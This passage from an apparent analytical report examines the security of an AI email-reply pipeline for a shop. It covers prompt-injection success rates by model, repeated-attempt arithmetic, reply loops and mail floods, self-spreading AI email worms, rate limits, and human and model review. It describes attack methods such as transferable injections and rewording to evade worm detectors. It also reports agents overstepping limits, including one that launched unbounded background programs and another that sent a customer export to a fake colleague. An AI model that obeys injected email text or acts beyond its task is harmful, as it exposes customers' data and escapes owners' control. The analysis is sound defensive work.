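The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, and a shop that buys a finished pipeline should ask which model it uses. Gray Swan does paid work for AI developers, but says it funds its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It developed some of the tracker's other benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's own model did worst here, which is some evidence that the partnership did not soften the results.

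OpenAI's published figures are harder to interpret. According to VentureBeat, the company's report on GPT-5.5 gives only one robustness score, which covers attacks already known to the company. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model, so a newer model can do worse than the one it replaces. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% against injections in outside content, which would mean that about one attack in 35 succeeded. The article appeared on a little-known news site, so the figure needs confirmation from OpenAI's own documents.

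The optimistic case rests mainly on Opus 5. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison 2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model controlled a web browser. It also says that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved. If the 129 scenarios were a fair sample of those a browser agent meets, the result would be compatible with an attack success rate of up to about 2.3%.

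How often these attacks succeed also depends on the software around the model. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 without additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. A shop that uses the same model through another vendor may not get the same safeguards.

A low rate of successful attacks may also mean that the attacker was weak. *Climbing the Hill* notes that two earlier methods for training an automated attacker never produced a successful attack on the leading models, so the attacker had no successes to learn from. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a stronger automated attacker, which the company trained partly because its latest models had already reached the ceiling of commonly used tests. Contests are also becoming more realistic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan competition that offers large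 prizes for successful injections against agent software in actual use.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A stranger can write to the shop as often as he likes. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
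| 1% | 14% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 3% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.02% | 0.3% | 2% | 18% |

Anthropic has reported that an adaptive attacker succeeds about 1% of the time, which PYMNTS describes as still a meaningful risk. The first row shows why. Someone who sent the shop 100 such messages, a tenth of one day's mail, would be more likely than not to succeed at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, however, and measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts:

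| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts, by the formula | Many attempts, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 99% after 100 | 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | almost 100% after 200 | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 7% after 15 | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 3% after 15 | 2.0% after 15 |

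The measurements for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. A likely reason for the gap is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of all scenarios were impossible to attack and attacks on the other half succeeded 2% of the time. The average rate would be 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts would succeed in only 43% of scenarios. The shop can't tell from the average whether its own system is one of the hard ones.

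VentureBeat's figures also show how much the setting matters. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed. On a graphical interface, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and still 57.1% with them.

A real attacker has advantages that the formula leaves out. An automatic reply shows him how the model responded, so he can adjust his next message. Once an attack works, he can use it again. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. The 44 attacks in their collection that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, with success rates between 44% and 81%. An attacker can therefore practise on his own copy of a popular product, where nobody will notice his failures, and write to the shop only when he has an attack that works.

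Better models still help. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 independent attempts. At 0.2% he needs 347, and at 0.02% almost 3,500. Many opportunists would give up or move on to a weaker system, and hundreds of strange messages would give the shop more chances to notice him. But if he spread 347 messages over a month, they would be little more than 1% of the shop's mail. Better resistance would be a more convincing solution if a single success did little harm, but in a pipeline that can search the whole mailbox, one may be enough to expose years of correspondence.

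## How do automatic replies cause loops and floods, and what do rate limits stop?

An attacker can misuse the shop's pipeline without fooling the model, because each message the pipeline answers makes it send a new one. If he controls where the reply goes, he can direct the shop's mail to someone else. If the reply goes to another automatic responder, the two may keep answering each other long after he stops sending messages.

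### Two responders answering each other

Suppose one of the shop's suppliers also runs a reply pipeline. The supplier emails the support mailbox about a late invoice, the shop's pipeline answers, the supplier's pipeline answers that, and so on. If each side takes a minute to reply, the shop sends this one address 720 replies a day, on top of its usual 1,000.

Two out-of-office notices can loop in the same way, but software can easily spot the repeated text. An exchange of thank-you messages between two language models is harder to spot because it looks much more like a real conversation.

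Replying to everyone on a thread makes a loop grow. If three pipelines share a thread and each replies to everyone, every message produces two more, and the tenth round alone contains 1,024 messages. Moore calls this "sorcerer's apprentice mode" in RFC 3834, the 2004 standard for automatic email responses, and gives it as one reason to send each reply to a single recipient, which would keep this loop to one message per round.

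Shapira and colleagues tried to cause loops in *Agents of Chaos*, the two-week trial in which researchers attacked six AI agents. They got the idea from a false alarm, when some agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly and their owner panicked and took one down. A person had actually been prompting the agents every few messages.

A researcher then made four attempts on Discord:

- The agent Ash had to check its files until nothing changed. It stopped after about three minutes.
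- Ash had to monitor a file that every check would alter. It started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the set-up was complete.
- Ash had to compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but ended the exchange after about six minutes.
- Ash and Flux had to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. This conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

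In the last attempt, the researcher had told the agents to keep talking, so it is weak evidence of how often loops start by accident. It also cost only 30 cents, assuming a price of $5 per million tokens for its 60,000 tokens.

An email loop could cost far more, because a pipeline usually rereads the whole thread before each reply. Suppose the shop and its supplier each write 200 tokens per message. By the end of the first day, the shop's model would have read about 104 million tokens, which would cost about $520 at the same price. The total cost grows with the square of the number of messages unless the software shortens the thread.

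### Replies aimed at someone else

An attacker can aim replies at a third party by contacting the shop and giving the victim's address as his own. One unwanted reply is a minor nuisance, but he can do the same with hundreds of other businesses.

Attackers have repeatedly abused companies' Zendesk help-desk software to flood other people with automatic confirmations. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) describes how Brian Krebs, the journalist who runs the site, received thousands of them within a few hours in October 2025, from the domains of Zendesk clients including The Washington Post, Discord and NordVPN. The attackers had opened support tickets in his name with companies that let anyone submit one. An anonymous request can give any email address, and if it arrives through a web form, there is no incoming email for SPF, DKIM or DMARC to check. The confirmations used fixed templates and no language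 model, but an AI reply pipeline that answers unverified addresses would be open to the same abuse.

Another wave followed in January 2026. Malwarebytes' *Spammers abuse Zendesk to flood inboxes with legitimate-looking emails, but why?* (2026) reports that some people complained of receiving more than 1,000 emails. Nobody had found malicious links in them, and Malwarebytes said it did not know what the attackers wanted. Zendesk responded by adding monitoring and limits, according to TechRadar's *Zendesk tickets hijacked in massive spam campaign*. But by February 5, the Austrian response team CERT.at was relaying reports of a new wave in its *Tageszusammenfassung* (2026), with some recipients getting hundreds of messages.

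Attackers can use a flood of emails to set up or hide another attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mail Bombing Attacks Fuel IT Helpdesk Impersonation Scams* describes a campaign in which attackers entered their targets' addresses in newsletter and registration forms across many websites. The security company Fortra found that a campaign delivered about 1,000 emails a day and up to 10,000 in all. The attackers then called the target on Microsoft Teams, posing as the company's IT department and offering to stop the flood. A flood can also hide a genuine warning about a payment or an account.

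KrebsOnSecurity argues that the Zendesk abuse would have been impossible if the companies had verified each address before replying to it. Verification would have prevented those emails, but a verification request is itself an automatic email to an address that a stranger supplied. The request should contain none of the stranger's text, and the shop might limit requests to one per address per day.

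Attackers also used the subject lines to send their own messages under a trusted name. Krebs received insults and warnings of a supposed police investigation. Other recipients saw fake legal demands and offers of free subscriptions. Zendesk advises its clients to accept tickets only from users they have added and to remove certain placeholders, which are slots in a template that software fills in from the ticket.

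Malwarebytes thought the attackers could change only the ticket's title and subject. An AI reply might let them influence the body as well, because a model often restates a question before answering it. If the question contains a link or a phone number, the recipient may see it repeated in a genuine email from the shop.

### Email text that spreads itself

The repeated text may also be an instruction. If a language model reads the recipient's mail too, it can follow the instruction, and the attack can spread from mailbox to mailbox without further work by the attacker.

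*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrated this in a laboratory. A worm is a hostile program that copies itself from one computer to the next. The target was an email assistant that stores incoming mail and, before writing anything, searches the store for similar messages to add to the model's context. When a search later retrieves the hostile email, the model copies its instructions into the new message, together with private details from other emails. The recipient's assistant stores that message, and the cycle can begin again.

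The researchers set up mailboxes for 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose emails are public, and put 100 real messages and the worm in each. When the assistant put 20 stored emails in the context, the whole sequence worked for about 20% of replies, so an infected assistant would infect about one new assistant for every five emails. Retrieval was the main obstacle. When the search returned 70% of the mailbox, the results included the hostile email 77.1% of the time if it opened with a paragraph about Enron, but only 19.5% of the time if it opened with greetings.

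Once retrieved, the worm copied itself and collected data more than 90% of the time until the eleventh hop from one employee to the next. By the twentieth hop, the rate was between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails were in the context. A peer-reviewed version, Cohen (2025), *Here Comes the AI Worm*, reports that each infected assistant compromised 20 others within one to three days.

These results come from simulations with older models and an assistant the researchers built. Unlike real correspondents, all the simulated recipients used the same kind of assistant. The worm also could not choose its recipients. It spread only in mail the assistant was already writing, so the stolen data went to the victim's correspondents instead of the attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats the study as proof that such a worm is feasible, but notes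 that the study did not observe one on public email systems.

A worm could spread even if vulnerable assistants were rare. Suppose 1% of the shop's correspondents used one, and a fifth of the replies to those correspondents carried the infection. The shop would infect one new assistant per 500 replies, or one every half day. If each infected pipeline had similar traffic and went unnoticed for a day, it would infect two others on average, and the worm would keep spreading.

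Later studies have used more realistic settings or newer models, though mostly not email. *AgentWorm* (2026) criticises the email study for using simplified assistants, and tests its own attack on the OpenClaw framework itself. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), AI assistants infected each other through material they shared. The researchers ran three simulations per model, each with 30 agents, three of which started with the hostile text. The text spread to 60–80% of agents that used GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Agents infected early on passed it to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others.

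Such text does not always spread well. *Mind Viruses* (2026) tested ideas that pass between agents in short one-on-one conversations, and in one example the infection rate was about 16% at the third hop. None of these figures gives an infection rate for mail between businesses, which will depend on how many recipients use vulnerable software and how much of the incoming text their replies repeat.

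Cohen and colleagues also built a defence that compares each reply with the emails in the model's context. If the reply shares too much text with them, the software warns the user before it goes out. The defence caught every worm in the main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless replies, so the shop's staff would have to check 15 harmless replies a day.

The defence did less well on a different set of emails, from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State. Its score for ranking worms above harmless replies (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) fell to between 0.79 and 0.97, depending on how it measured shared text. Cohen and colleagues didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker might try to make each model reword the text. In the *Share-Borne AI Virus* experiments, agents often kept the goal of the hostile text but reworded the instruction to pass it on. Rewording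 like this could get past a defence that compares wording.

### The rules of 2004

RFC 3834 addresses loops, floods and the relaying of other people's text. Moore wrote it with out-of-office notices and simple email services in mind, but most of its rules also suit AI replies:

| Rule in RFC 3834 | For AI replies |
|---|---|
| Never answer every message blindly | Carries over. Program code can decide which messages get no answer before the model runs. |
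| Do not answer a message marked as automatic, meaning that its Auto-Submitted field has any value except "no" | Carries over. The shop may need an exception for its own contact form. |
| Mark one's own replies as "auto-replied" in the same field | Carries over. |
| Never send a reply to an empty return address | Carries over. Automatic messages often have one so that nobody answers them. |
| Send each reply to one address only | Carries over. |
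| Repeat no significant content from the incoming message | Mostly carries over. A reply can mention the order without quoting the customer. |
| Send no more than a few kilobytes unless the owner of the address is known to have asked | Carries over, especially for invoices and other attachments. |
| Send the same absence notice to the same sender at most once in several days, seven by default | Breaks the conversation. |

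The last rule stops a loop between two out-of-office notices after one message from each. It was the best rule for ending loops, but an AI pipeline has to give it up because customers may need more than one reply within a week. For example, if the shop's pipeline asks a customer which of her two orders she means, she needs another reply soon after she answers.

The shop still needs a rate limit that applies whatever the other side does, because the marks work only if other people's software cooperates. If the supplier's pipeline neither marks its own messages nor recognises the shop's mark, the loop continues. An attacker who forges a customer's message will not mark it as automatic either.

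### The token bucket

Software often enforces a rate limit with an algorithm called a token bucket. These tokens are permits to send, unrelated to the word fragments that a model reads. The bucket starts full, with *b* tokens. Each reply uses one token, and new ones arrive at a steady rate *r* until the bucket is full. If the bucket is empty, the software either holds the reply until a token arrives or passes it to staff.

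During a time *t*, the pipeline can use at most the *b* tokens that were there at the start and the *rt* tokens that arrive later. The number of replies that leave is therefore at most

*b* + *rt*

Suppose the shop allows each destination a burst of *b* = 5 replies and a refill rate of *r* = 6 an hour. If a flood begins when staff go home and they notice it eight hours later, the victim will have received at most 5 + 6 × 8 = 53 replies. Without a limit, an attacker who triggered one reply a minute would have made the shop send 480.

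The burst size lets an honest customer send several messages in quick succession, and doubling it to 10 would add only five replies to the total. How quickly staff notice the loop matters much more. If they noticed after four hours, the maximum would fall to 29 replies. If nobody noticed for nine days, which is how long Ash and Flux kept talking, it would rise to 1,301.

A token bucket therefore slows a loop without ending it. To end it, the shop can also cap the total number of automatic replies in a thread, for example at ten, and then hand the conversation to a person. Few customers with a simple question about a parcel should need more than ten replies.

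### Whose replies to count

The same bucket has very different effects depending on which replies share it:

| One bucket for each | What it limits | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Replies to one person who keeps writing | Uses more sender addresses |
| Destination | A flood from the shop to one mailbox, or a loop with one address | Uses many businesses, or several addresses that deliver to the same mailbox |
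| Thread | A loop within one conversation | Starts a new thread each time |
| Pipeline (one overall limit) | The shop's total output | Uses up the limit, so that customers wait |

A per-sender limit is the easiest to defeat, because someone who owns a domain can create as many addresses on it as they like, and those addresses can all pass DMARC. With the same settings, each address can trigger 53 replies in eight hours, so 19 addresses can trigger 1,007. If the attacker copies the victim on every message and the pipeline replies to everyone on the thread, the victim receives all 1,007.

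With a limit per destination, the victim would receive at most 53, however many senders were involved. The software should count each recipient of a reply separately, including anyone copied in. Where it can recognise variants of an address that reach the same mailbox, it should count them as one recipient.

A single business cannot prevent a flood that comes from many businesses. If 200 companies each had this limit, a victim could receive 1,000 messages at once and 10,600 within eight hours without any company exceeding its limit. Attackers flooded Krebs's inbox through Zendesk even though it had rate limits, and Zendesk told him the attackers had used its systems in a "distributed, many-against-one manner". Only a service that sends mail for many businesses can count the messages to one address across all of them. The newsletter service Mailchimp does something similar, according to Infosecurity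 Magazine. If someone signs an address up for many lists in quick succession, Mailchimp blocks it from joining more for 24 hours.

An overall limit on replies protects the shop's reputation and limits its spending on the model, but an attacker can use it to keep customers from getting prompt replies, without having to deceive the model. The shop receives about 42 messages an hour. Suppose it allows 60 replies an hour in total and an attacker sends 540 messages an hour. If the pipeline treats all messages alike, it can promptly answer only about one in ten, including about four of the 42 real ones.

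The shop can make this harder by applying the limits per sender and destination first, so no single address can use up the shared allowance. It can also reserve most of the allowance for customers whose addresses match an order and whose messages pass DMARC. People who have never bought anything would then share the rest with the attacker, so staff should be able to find and answer their messages.

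A limit on outgoing replies doesn't reduce the work of reading and storing incoming mail. In another *Agents of Chaos* case, a researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations, which made them keep a growing file on each exchange. The researcher then sent about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 MB each, and the owner's mail server stopped working. A better-equipped server would have handled the total of about 100 MB, but the agents had not warned their owner about the growing burden. The shop needs separate limits on the size and number of messages it accepts, and should apply them before the model runs.

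### A single harmful reply

Rate limits restrict how many messages an agent can send, regardless of their content. The agent that sent a fake colleague an export of 247 business customers did so in a single email, which any limit that allows replies at all would have let through.

A worm can also stay within a per-destination limit, since it needs to reach each new mailbox only once. An overall limit slows the worm, but not by much unless the shop sets the limit below its normal traffic.

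Rate limits are more useful against repeated injection attempts, because they restrict how often an attacker can try a message and learn from the reply. But the attacker can spread attempts over many addresses. A limit that counts only outgoing replies also doesn't stop the model from reading further messages, and the attacker may not need a reply if the model can send data out another way.

### Automatic shut-off

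The bucket would let out at most 53 replies in eight hours if nobody intervened. Software can intervene within minutes by pausing replies when it detects unusual volume. If it paused replies to a destination ten minutes after a flood began, the bucket would have let out at most six.

The shop first needs to know its usual volume of replies. Fortra advises security teams to compare the volume of mail each recipient gets with a normal baseline. This advice is for companies whose staff receive the flood, but a sender can make the same comparison. The software should count the replies the pipeline tries to send, because the rate limit reduces the number actually sent.

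Suppose the shop pauses the whole pipeline at three times its average volume, or 125 attempted replies an hour. A flood of one message a second would cross that threshold in about two minutes. An attacker who triggered 80 replies an hour would stay below it all day, since normal mail adds only 42. But if all 80 went to one mailbox, they would cross a separate threshold of ten an hour per destination within about eight minutes.

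A shut-off can also stop automatic replies to genuine customers. A courier strike, for example, might triple the number of questions about parcels and trigger the shut-off on the day customers most want answers. An attacker could also trigger it deliberately, leaving staff to handle up to 1,000 real messages a day as well as the attacker's. The shop should first pause the affected destination, thread or sender, and stop the whole pipeline only if the unusual volume continues.

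A pause should also be easy to reverse. The pipeline can keep accepting mail and saving drafts while it alerts someone, who then decides whether to resume sending. In *Agents of Chaos*, an owner took down an agent over a loop that a person was feeding. The owner could have paused the agent's messages instead and checked who was feeding the loop.

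## Does human review catch the replies that should not be sent?

A reviewer can judge a draft only by what the screen shows and what they already know. The shop's staff would notice a draft that swore at a customer, but they would probably approve the one that tells a customer's former partner where she lives, because it is polite, answers the question and contains nothing false.

### What a draft shows and what it hides

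| Fault | Can the reviewer see it in the draft? | What else the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rude or strange wording | Yes | Nothing |
| An invented policy | Only if they know the real one | The policy itself |
| An unexpected recipient | Only if the screen lists every full address | Who joined the thread, and when |
| An answer to an impostor | No | Whether the sender's address passed DMARC and matches the order |
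| Another customer's record | Rarely | The name and email address stored with that record |
| Private data inside a link | Rarely | The full web address |

Reviewers who make an extra effort can still miss a problem if they lack the information that would reveal it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others. A reviewer's confidence in a reply is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to send.

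Responses to data requests provide some evidence on how organisations handle possible impostors. Under the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them, and the organisation should check who is asking. *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* (2022) reports that researchers sent 334 such requests and 58 organisations supplied the data without any check. Other organisations use weak checks. *GDPR* (2020), a paper on how organisations answer these requests, found that some relied on the sender's email address or asked for details such as a date of birth, which a former partner would know.

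### What the review screen needs

Next to the draft and the message it answers, the shop's review screen should show:

- **The sender's status.** Did the message pass DMARC, and does its address match the one stored with the order?
- **The exact destinations.** The screen should give every address in full, including those in copy, and mark any that are new to the thread.
- **The data retrieved and its owner.** For each record, the reviewer needs to see whose it is and whether the pipeline found it by email address or only by name.
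- **Links and attachments.** The reviewer needs the whole web address behind each link and a safe way to read each attachment.

Program code should supply these facts, because an attacker who had deceived the model could also shape any summary it wrote for the reviewer. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks in which human reviewers see a harmless-looking summary.

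Displaying the sender's address to staff is not enough. Zheng and Becker (2022), in *Presenting Suspicious Details in User-Facing E-mail Headers Does Not Improve Phishing Detection*, tested whether people would spot more phishing if they saw only details such as the sender and recipient, without the persuasive text. It did not help, and fewer than 30% of participants detected most of the phishing emails. The software should therefore compare the sender's address with the customer's and display the result, for example "This address does not belong to the customer who placed the order."

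Opening a draft can also leak data. In May 2026 Willison discussed a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that could email its own user without approval. As in the Salesforce attack, images leaked private data, this time when the user opened the agent's message. The shop's review screen should show plain text and load no external content.

### Clinicians checking drafted answers

The most relevant experiment on reviewing AI-written messages comes from medicine. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted answers, which they edited before sending. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

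The 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft, and only one addressed all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

In some ways the shop's staff would have a harder task than the physicians. More than a fifth of the physicians' drafts were faulty, a far higher share than the shop should expect, and the physicians were experts on the subject. But a mistake in a simulation harms nobody, so the physicians may have read less carefully than they would at work. The sample was also small, with twenty people from one hospital system. The errors concerned medical content, so the study doesn't show how often a reviewer would catch an impostor.

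Clinicians in real clinics seem to intervene more. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies published between 2023 and 2025 on AI-drafted answers. In real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. This is compatible with Biro and colleagues' findings, because a clinician can improve a draft's tone and leave its false statement in place. Better drafts may also give reviewers less reason to read closely.

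A draft can also be based on a mistake about who wrote the message. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Tse and colleagues of messages about patients aged 12 to 17, some of them written by a proxy such as a parent. GPT-4 recognised the proxy in 76% of the proxy-written messages. Most of its mistakes did not lead it to disclose confidential information that nobody had asked for, which happened in fewer than 1% of cases. But a reviewer who read only the answer might not have noticed that the model had misidentified the writer.

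### Why people accept a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

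When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Rating a mammogram requires difficult judgement, whereas the shop's staff can look up whether an address matches an order, so they should depend less on the model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that showing people the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help and sometimes makes them trust wrong answers more. The review screen should therefore make the facts easy to check and leave out the model's explanation of why its draft is right.

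Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's. The shop could first show the reviewer the sender's status and the order, ask "May this person see this record?", and show the draft only after the reviewer answers. This takes longer, but the reviewer would have to consider the sender before reading a fluent reply written as if the sender's identity were confirmed.

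### Looking for something that almost never appears

People miss many fraudulent emails even when fraud is common. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants labelled 25.3% of the phishing emails as legitimate and 11.2% of the legitimate ones as phishing. *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024) tested 115 students and staff at a university. An email that claimed to come from a known sender deceived 88% of them, while one that asked for credit card details deceived 30%.

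People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, who gave 30 undergraduates brief training and 300 emails each. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and the students detected a smaller share of them at 1%. Each student saw only three attacks at that rate, so the estimate is rough. But *You shall not pass* found the same pattern when people compared faces with identity documents. They made more errors on whichever was rarer, matches or mismatches, even when the rarer kind made up 20% of cases.

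The shop's reviewers would face much lower rates. Suppose one draft in 10,000 is harmful and a proper check of the sender, the record and the text takes 90 seconds. A reviewer could then check 320 drafts in an eight-hour shift and would see a harmful one about once a month.

### Approving an agent's requests all day

Programming agents provide the largest body of data on routine approval. Claude Code used to ask for approval before running most commands, and users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands were probably safe. Users rejected 39% of Claude's longer plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones,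 but a user may also reject a plan because they want something else.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

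Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. The decline within sessions may also exaggerate the effect of fatigue, because testers who got through 50 requests may already have been hastier than the others. Reviewing would be the main task for the shop's reviewers, whereas it interrupted the testers' work. I expect the shop's reviewers would catch more than 13.6%, though not necessarily more than the physicians did.

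Repetition may matter more than workload. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined how 112 clinicians responded to warnings and reminders in electronic health records. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per patient visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones. It did not fall with the number of patients a clinician saw, or over the months after a new reminder appeared.

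This study was observational, and clinicians may have good reasons to dismiss a reminder. But *Eyes on the Phish(er)* also found no harm from a heavier workload. Participants with more work fell for an average of 2.60 of four phishing emails, compared with 2.79 for those with less. The shop should therefore limit repeated warnings, such as a flag on every new address.

### A second model as reviewer

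A second model doesn't get tired, and it can check drafts at night. Anthropic's auto mode uses one to decide whether Claude Code may carry out an action. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, it blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), and this rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Willison accepts that this is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but points out that 11% of the commands would still have gone through.

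Adding a person to check the commands that the second model allowed would have helped very little. Testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, which would have brought the total stopped to 943, or 89.6% of dangerous commands. They would have been expected to refuse about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the model's, so the dangerous commands that the model missed seem to have been hard for people to recognise too.

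The earlier article describes how the checker works. It sees the user's messages and the action that Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations or the files and web pages that Claude has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that Claude cannot talk the checker into a bad decision, and the outside material so that injected text in it never reaches the checker. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first one blocked:

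| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real ones) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 artificial ones) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The measured miss rate was 17%, but with only 52 real cases, the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30% (at 95% confidence). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

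The shop can't copy this design directly, because Claude Code's checker treats the user's messages as evidence of what the user wants, and the person writing to the shop may be the attacker. The checker could mistake a false claim such as "I confirmed my new address by phone" for consent. The shop's second model should instead receive the owner's rules, the facts that program code has established about the sender and the record, and the draft. However, an attacker may have influenced the draft too. Using another developer's model would not necessarily solve this, since the attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan contest also worked on every other model there.

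The shop could divide the work between the first stage and its staff. If the first stage held the shop's drafts at the same rate as Anthropic's harmless actions, it would hold about 85 a day. Staff could review those 85 instead of letting a second stage release most of them. At 90 seconds each, the reviews would take just over two hours.

### Five ways to arrange review

| Arrangement | What happens if nobody acts | Can it prevent harm? |
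|---|---|---|
| A person approves every reply | The reply waits | Yes, if the reviewer notices the problem |
| A person approves first contacts or sensitive content | Held replies wait and the rest leave | Yes, but only among the held replies |
| The system delays sending and lets staff cancel | The reply leaves | Only if someone objects in time |
| A second model checks each draft | The model's decision stands | Yes, if the model recognises the problem |
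| A person reads a random sample after sending | The reply has already left | No, except by preventing repeats |

A cancel window differs from approval because replies are sent unless somebody stops them. If the shop held each reply for ten minutes, about seven would be waiting at any moment, and somebody would have to read every one before it was sent to get the protection of full review. At night, all the replies would go out unread. The delay is still useful if other software can act during it, for instance by cancelling replies when it detects a sudden flood.

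If only replies to new contacts need approval, an attacker can easily avoid review by asking a harmless question about opening hours, waiting for staff to approve the answer, and then writing again as a known contact. Rules about content are stronger if program code checks the finished reply for particular data, such as a street address from an order, than if a model has to decide what counts as sensitive, as Jarvis did with the Social Security number in *Agents of Chaos*.

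Staff also need more choices than "approve" and "reject". According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents offer simple confirmation for straightforward actions and a second option that lets a person change the details or add information before the agent continues. A reviewer who suspects an impostor could use an option like the second to redirect the reply to the email address stored with the order.

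The shop should measure how well its reviewers do, whatever arrangement it chooses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that review can fail unnoticed long before a harmful reply gets through. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors. If the shop planted two faulty drafts a day and staff caught 40 of the 60 in a month, the true catch rate would probably lie between 54% and 77%. The software must stop the planted drafts from being sent even when someone approves them. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest regular breaks and rotation between tasks. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the data to judge staff.

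### When review pays for itself

Let *p* be the probability that a draft would do serious harm, *c* the share of harmful drafts that reviewers stop, and *L* the average loss from one that gets through. Review is worth its cost if

cost per message < *p* × *c* × *L*

At $20 an hour, a 90-second check costs $0.50. Suppose 1 in 10,000 replies is harmful (*p*) and reviewers catch 80% of those (*c*). Reviewing a message then prevents an expected loss of $0.80 if a harmful reply costs $10,000, which is more than the check costs, but only $0.08 if a harmful reply costs $1,000. Review breaks even when a harmful reply costs $6,250.

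A catch rate of 80% is generous in view of the experiments. With the same *p* and cost, the result changes a great deal:

| Share of harmful drafts caught | Benefit per message if *L* = $10,000 | Loss at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (assumed) | $0.80 | $6,250 |
| 33% (physicians in the simulation) | $0.33 | about $15,000 |
| 13.6% (testers approving commands) | $0.14 | about $37,000 |
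| 5% (testers after 50 or more requests) | $0.05 | $100,000 |

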